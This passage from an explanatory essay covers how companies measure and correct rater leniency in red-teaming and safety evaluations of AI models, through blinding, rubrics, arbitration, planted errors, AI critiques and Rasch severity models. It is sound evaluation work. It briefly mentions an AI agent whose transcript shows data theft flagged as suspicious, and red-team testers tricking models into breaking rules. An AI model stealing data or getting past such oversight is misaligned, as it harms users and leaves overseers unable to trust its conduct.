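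### Hiding names and separating the jobs

Besides hiding the models' names, companies should hide from raters whether the tester thought the attack had worked, because a hurried rater could copy that verdict.

A company can test whether names affect its own raters by changing only the labels on a pair of texts and checking whether the raters' choices change. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) used this method with 14 AI models, which compared the same pairs of literary texts with no labels, with true labels, and with the "human" and "AI" labels swapped.

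People also tend to be generous to their own work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), contractors planted bugs in code, described them, and rated those descriptions alongside critiques by AI models. They typically rated their own descriptions higher than independent raters did. When the researchers later measured the quality of human critiques, they did not let contractors rate their own.

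A tester who rates their own attacks has a similar conflict of interest, though it may lead them to count too many violations instead of too few. STAR's participants could attack in some conversations and rate others, but they never saw the same conversation twice. Testers still recorded whether they thought the model had broken a rule, which is worth keeping because the tester knows best what the probe was trying to get.

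### Rubrics and quoted evidence

A rubric can settle doubtful cases in advance. OpenAI once had people score summaries for accuracy from 1 to 7, and its instructions capped the score at 5 if a summary contained anything, however small, that the original text didn't mention. Raters weren't allowed to score higher even if they wanted to forgive a trivial addition. The cap doesn't help with additions that raters don't notice.

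In the STAR study by Weidinger and colleagues, raters disagreed about several kinds of case that a red-teaming rubric could cover, including fictional stories that contained harmful stereotypes and conversations in which the model obeyed the rule at first but broke it later. Some raters excused the later failures because the tester had forced or tricked the model. Tricking the model is a red-teamer's job, so a rater who accepts this reason could excuse most successful attacks. The rubric could require raters to judge what the model wrote, regardless of how the tester obtained it.

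Raters from the group under attack were clearly stricter than outsiders only on hate speech (50% of ratings against 41%), not on stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to cite a refusal or disclaimer when they passed a conversation, but also more likely to fail a model for not challenging a user's prejudice, so they weren't simply more lenient.

Companies could also require raters who pass an output to quote its most worrying passage and explain why the rubric allows it. In the family phone plan example, a rater who skimmed would have to look for the sentence about switching off the alert. A charitable rater would have to write down the assumption that parent and child had agreed to the tracking, and a second rater could see that nothing in the conversation supported it.

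STAR required raters to write reasons for every mark, but it had no comparison group that didn't, so it doesn't show that writing reasons makes raters stricter. Wu's experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does, because people in it justified choices they had never made. If a written reason includes a quotation, someone else at least has a specific passage to check.

### Sending disagreements to an arbitrator

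Two raters scored each STAR conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken". If their scores differed by at least two points, an arbitrator read the conversation and both raters' reasons, then added a third score and an explanation. The researchers kept all three scores and report that arbitrators typically weighed both arguments instead of just picking a side.

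The two-step threshold misses some important disagreements. If one rater chooses "probably broken" and the other "probably not broken", one has failed the conversation and the other has passed it, but no arbitrator sees it because the ratings are only one step apart. A company that publishes a violation rate would do better to send every such split to arbitration.

Arbitration can't catch violations that both raters pass. If each rater catches 60% of violations and their mistakes are independent, 16% get past both, so even a perfect arbitrator could raise the share caught to at most 84%. If the raters forgive exactly the same replies, they never disagree about a violation, and the share stays at 60%.

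### Planting errors with known answers

To find out what raters miss, a company can mix in outputs whose correct ratings it already knows. Suppose a rater flags 30 of 50 planted violations and four of 200 planted harmless outputs. The rater's estimated sensitivity (Se) is 60%, and the estimated specificity (Sp) is 98%. These estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of about 45% to 74% for sensitivity and 95% to 99.5% for specificity.

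Planted errors need to resemble real ones. McAleese and colleagues asked their contractors to plant bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were more severe and harder for people to find than bugs that raters had already caught in ordinary work. The planted bugs could therefore make raters look worse than they are, while the previously caught bugs would make them look better, because that set includes only bugs that somebody noticed.

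The answer key can also be wrong. *Tampered ML* (2026) inserted flaws into the designs of published experiments. Reviewers compared each altered design with the original and chose the one they thought was sounder. After learning what the flaw was, they judged it valid, ambiguous or invalid. A company could use the same check to discard planted violations that experts don't accept as violations.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a case where such a check mattered. Raters accepted an AI model's verdict that an agent's behaviour was suspicious, and the transcript contained the data theft that the model had described. They seemed to have relied too much on the model only because their answer conflicted with the official label. That label apparently recorded whether the theft had succeeded, not whether the agent had acted suspiciously. An employer that trusted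 it would have penalised the raters for a correct answer.

### AI-written critiques

Raters who miss faults may catch more if an AI model first lists possible problems. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that someone had written to be misleading. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that the critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws.

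McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. They compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python. The contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the bugs planted in the code, but it also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

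In a further test, CriticGPT reviewed answers that a human rater had called "flawless" when preparing ChatGPT's training data. Most didn't involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with its critique, and in 24% of cases they said the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

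These two percentages aren't directly comparable. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT had criticised half the answers, the contractors would have downgraded 12% of the total. Some contractors may also have accepted an incorrect criticism.

In red-teaming, a rater who accepts an invented fault records a harmless reply as a violation. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones, and they didn't know which balance of the two would be best for training a model.

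Later experiments on AI assistance are less encouraging. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared unassisted raters with groups that received nine kinds of help. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning relied on them too much when the AI was wrong. The AI was more accurate than people when it was very confident, but less accurate when it was unsure. A company might therefore gain more by giving people the cases where the AI is unsure than by showing them the AI's opinion on every case.

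AI assistance can mislead raters even when they take their time. In one example from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, three raters working without assistance all chose the correct option, A. Another three saw the question broken into smaller parts with an AI's answers, one of which favoured option B with 80% confidence. All three chose B, although they spent 57 to 347 seconds on the question, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for the unassisted raters. The researchers picked this example from a ranking by effect size, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

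Planted errors can measure this kind of over-reliance. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos alone, then rated them again with an AI's scores visible. The researchers had altered 26 of those scores, making nine too generous and 17 too harsh. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the alterations. A company could similarly plant false critiques before relying on AI assistance for safety ratings.

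### Correcting a reported violation rate

Once a company has estimated sensitivity and specificity, it can correct its violation rate. The equation for the observed rate, which gave 5.1% for a true rate of 7% in an earlier example, also works in reverse:

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Here q is the reported rate and p is the corrected one. Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges. If q is 7.8%, Se is 0.60 and Sp is 0.98, then p is 0.058 ÷ 0.58, or 10%. The formula also corrects 4.9% to 5%, which restores the two-to-one ratio between the models in the earlier comparison.

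*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is small. The table shows why, using the lenient expert and the weak rater from the signal detection example.

| Rater | Se | Sp | Se + Sp − 1 | Change in corrected rate if reported rate rises by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater in the example above | 60% | 98% | 0.58 | 1.7 points |
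| Lenient expert | 50% | 98% | 0.48 | 2.1 points |
| Weak rater | 50% | 69% | 0.19 | 5.3 points |
| Rater who is nearly guessing | 52% | 50% | 0.02 | 50 points |

If the denominator is zero, the rater flags harmless outputs at the same rate as violations. The flags then contain no information about the true violation rate, so the formula cannot estimate it.

Even with a good rater, the correction is only as precise as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity it uses. For the rater who flagged four of 200 harmless outputs, a reported rate of 7.8% corrects to about 5% if the true specificity is 95%, and to about 12% if it is 99.5%. Uncertainty about sensitivity alone would give a range of about 8% to 13%. Lee and colleagues propose dividing the known answers between harmful and harmless outputs to narrow the overall margin of error. With these figures, roughly 70% of the known answers should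 be harmless outputs, because most real outputs are harmless and a small error in specificity affects every harmless output.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes this uncertainty in its margins of error. The researchers used an AI judge to decide whether reviewers of scientific papers had made similar points. When tested against known answers, the judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones. The researchers recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, varying the judge's accuracy and the sample of papers each time, and used the middle 95% of the results as the range.

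Such margins can be too wide to support a conclusion. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer's results differed by 11.3 percentage points between two test conditions. The correction, which accounts for the scorer's errors, reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

The formula can also return impossible values. If the rater in the example reports a rate of 1%, the corrected rate is −1.7%, because a specificity of 98% means a false-alarm rate of 2%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that this happens whenever the reported rate is below the false-alarm rate. Researchers often replace the negative number with zero, but a company shouldn't present that zero as evidence of a perfectly safe model. The true rate may be low, or the specificity estimate may be wrong.

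The formula also cannot correct a reported rate of zero, which stays at zero or turns negative however few violations the raters catch. In *Catching One in Five*, the researchers knew what share of the *types* of failure their judge could find, but the formula needs the share of individual failures it catches. A judge that finds one common type and misses four rare ones could still catch most failures.

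A company also needs to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model it tests. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two systems each failed half the time, but the second system's measured failure rate was 60%. Correcting that figure with the judge's error rates on the first system would give 73%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected figure.

If careful raters can re-rate a random sample of the real outputs, the company doesn't need to plant errors. Suppose ordinary raters flag 8% of the sample and careful raters flag 11%. If the ordinary raters flag 7.8% of the full set, the company can add the three-point difference and report 10.8%. This is a simple version of a method that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers. The method takes more work when violations are rare, because the careful raters have to read many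 harmless outputs to find a few violations.

### Estimating each rater's severity

The correction above treats violations as present or absent, but many rating forms use a scale, and people use scales very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic ratings, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One rater gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time.

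Psychologists who study exam marking use the many-facet Rasch model to separate a rater's severity from the quality of the work:

log(P_k ÷ P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it. θ is the output's quality, δ is the item's difficulty, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the difficulty of moving up to score k. All four are measured in logits (natural logarithms of the odds). The model includes δ because it may be harder to score well on accuracy than on fluency.

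Suppose a form offers only "pass" and "fail", and the right-hand side is zero for one rater and one output. That rater has a 50% chance of passing the output. For a rater who is one logit more lenient, the right-hand side for the same output is 1, and the chance of a pass is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%.

In this example, a higher score means a better output, so a higher α means a stricter rater. On a scale where higher scores mean more harm, the same formula gives a higher α to raters who flag less, so anyone comparing studies has to check which way each scale runs.

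The model can separate severity from quality only if raters score some of the same outputs. Suppose one rater passes 73% of chatbot X's outputs and another passes 50% of chatbot Y's. Either X is better or its rater is more lenient. If both raters also score a shared set of outputs and show the same gap there, the gap comes from the raters. Two raters who share no outputs can still be compared through a third who shares some with each, but comparisons through longer chains are less certain.

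Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the statistical model to OpenAI's old ratings of summaries. Fifteen people had rated summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models. Three raters were consistently lenient, and three others tended to be severe. Before the adjustment, T5 had the highest-rated AI summaries. Afterwards, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

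The differences between raters are more convincing than the new ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed each source separately because they couldn't fit a single analysis with source as a factor to the data. Separate analyses don't automatically share a zero point, so the adjusted scores may not be fully comparable. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept.

The standard model also assumes that a rater's severity is constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that severity may vary with what the rater is judging and with the order of the work. A red-teaming rater who gets used to ugly replies might be strict in the morning and lenient by the afternoon, which a single severity estimate would hide. Repeating a few known items throughout the day would reveal the change.

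Leniency that all the raters share doesn't show up in the severity estimates. If every rater becomes one logit more lenient, the ratings look exactly as they would if every output had improved by one logit. Analysts usually deal with this by setting the average severity to zero, which makes a uniformly generous team appear balanced. Planted violations can reveal the problem because the company knows their correct marks from another source.

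### Do AI judges remove leniency?

AI judges can be lenient too, even though they don't get tired or worry about losing work. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared how 13 automated judges and people graded answers to trivia questions, and found that the automated judges tended to be lenient. However, the judges that agreed best with people were more likely to reject right answers than to accept wrong ones. The researchers also warn that high agreement can hide a large bias. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers can still score a model ten points too high if all its mistakes favour the model.

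Those judges are now old, but newer ones also differ in severity. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments for hatefulness. All nine flagged hatefulness more readily than the median human, which gave them lower severity scores because a higher score on the paper's scale means flagging less. Across a wider set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to flag less. The human median isn't necessarily correct, so the study doesn't show whether people were too lenient or the models too strict.

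The models' strictness also depended on the question. Relative to their overall severity, they applied the label "hate speech" readily but were generally more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. Reversing the order of the questions made most models flag less, though the change was statistically significant only for the four least capable. It almost halved the odds that GPT-OSS 120B, one of those four, would choose the more hateful of two neighbouring answers.

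In essay marking, by contrast, AI judges appear strict, if "strict" simply means giving low scores. In Sunkavalli (2026), *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 models marked 977 Brazilian students' practice essays from 0 to 1,000. Eleven were harsher than the human markers, with the harshest averaging 189 points below the human marks. The other model averaged 30 points above them, making the spread 219 points. On English essays, the models' average scores spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained human markers differed by about 1%.

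All 12 judges' scores correlated similarly with the human marks on the Brazilian essays, from 0.47 to 0.56. A correlation doesn't change if a judge deducts 100 points from every essay, so a company that chooses a judge by correlation won't learn how severe it is.

A new version of a judge can also score differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than its predecessor. If a company updates its judge between two safety tests, its chatbot may seem to get better or worse when it hasn't changed. Sunkavalli calculates that re-scoring the same 20 essays would usually be enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study, while detecting the smallest would take about 100 essays.

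Correcting the average severity doesn't correct every judgement. At a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. After Sunkavalli adjusted the judge's scores using 100 human-marked essays, it wrongly failed 10% but wrongly passed 16%. The adjustment greatly reduced total errors but passed many more weak essays, which in a safety test would be equivalent to passing more violations.

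AI judges can also be lenient about dangerous replies. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three models grade 3,000 chatbot messages from conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 9.7% of replies in crisis situations as failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 30.8%. Gemini gave top marks to one reply even though the person receiving it had the means of self-harm at hand. On the 0–5 scale for crisis handling, it scored replies 1.89 points higher on average than a psychologist did.

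The psychologist had helped design the test, and no second expert checked the scores, so the 1.89 points are only a rough guide. Keeman and Keeman also report that Gemini favoured its own family's replies, scoring them 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. Much of that gap may be general leniency, because Gemini scored the whole set of messages about 0.7 points higher than the other judges did.

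Averaging several judges doesn't remove a lenient judge's influence. If two judges rate a dangerous reply 1 out of 5 and a third rates it 5, the average is 2.3, which passes if the threshold is 2. A company could instead have a person review any reply that at least one judge fails, although reviewers would then read more false alarms.

People and AI judges also struggle with different cases, which matters when a company divides the work between them. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to the ratings that eight people and 17 small language models gave 1,600 summaries. They counted a case as hard if its ratings were unusually far from the Rasch model's predictions. When the task was to check a summary's facts against the original article, 75% of cases were hard for the AI judges and 51% for people. For coherence,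 35% were hard for the AI judges and 57% for people.

The three judges in Keeman and Keeman's study agreed much more on whether a user was in crisis than on most aspects of the chatbot's reply. When they erred about a crisis, they tended to flag too many conversations. A company could therefore let AI judges pick out possible crises and have trained people rate the replies.
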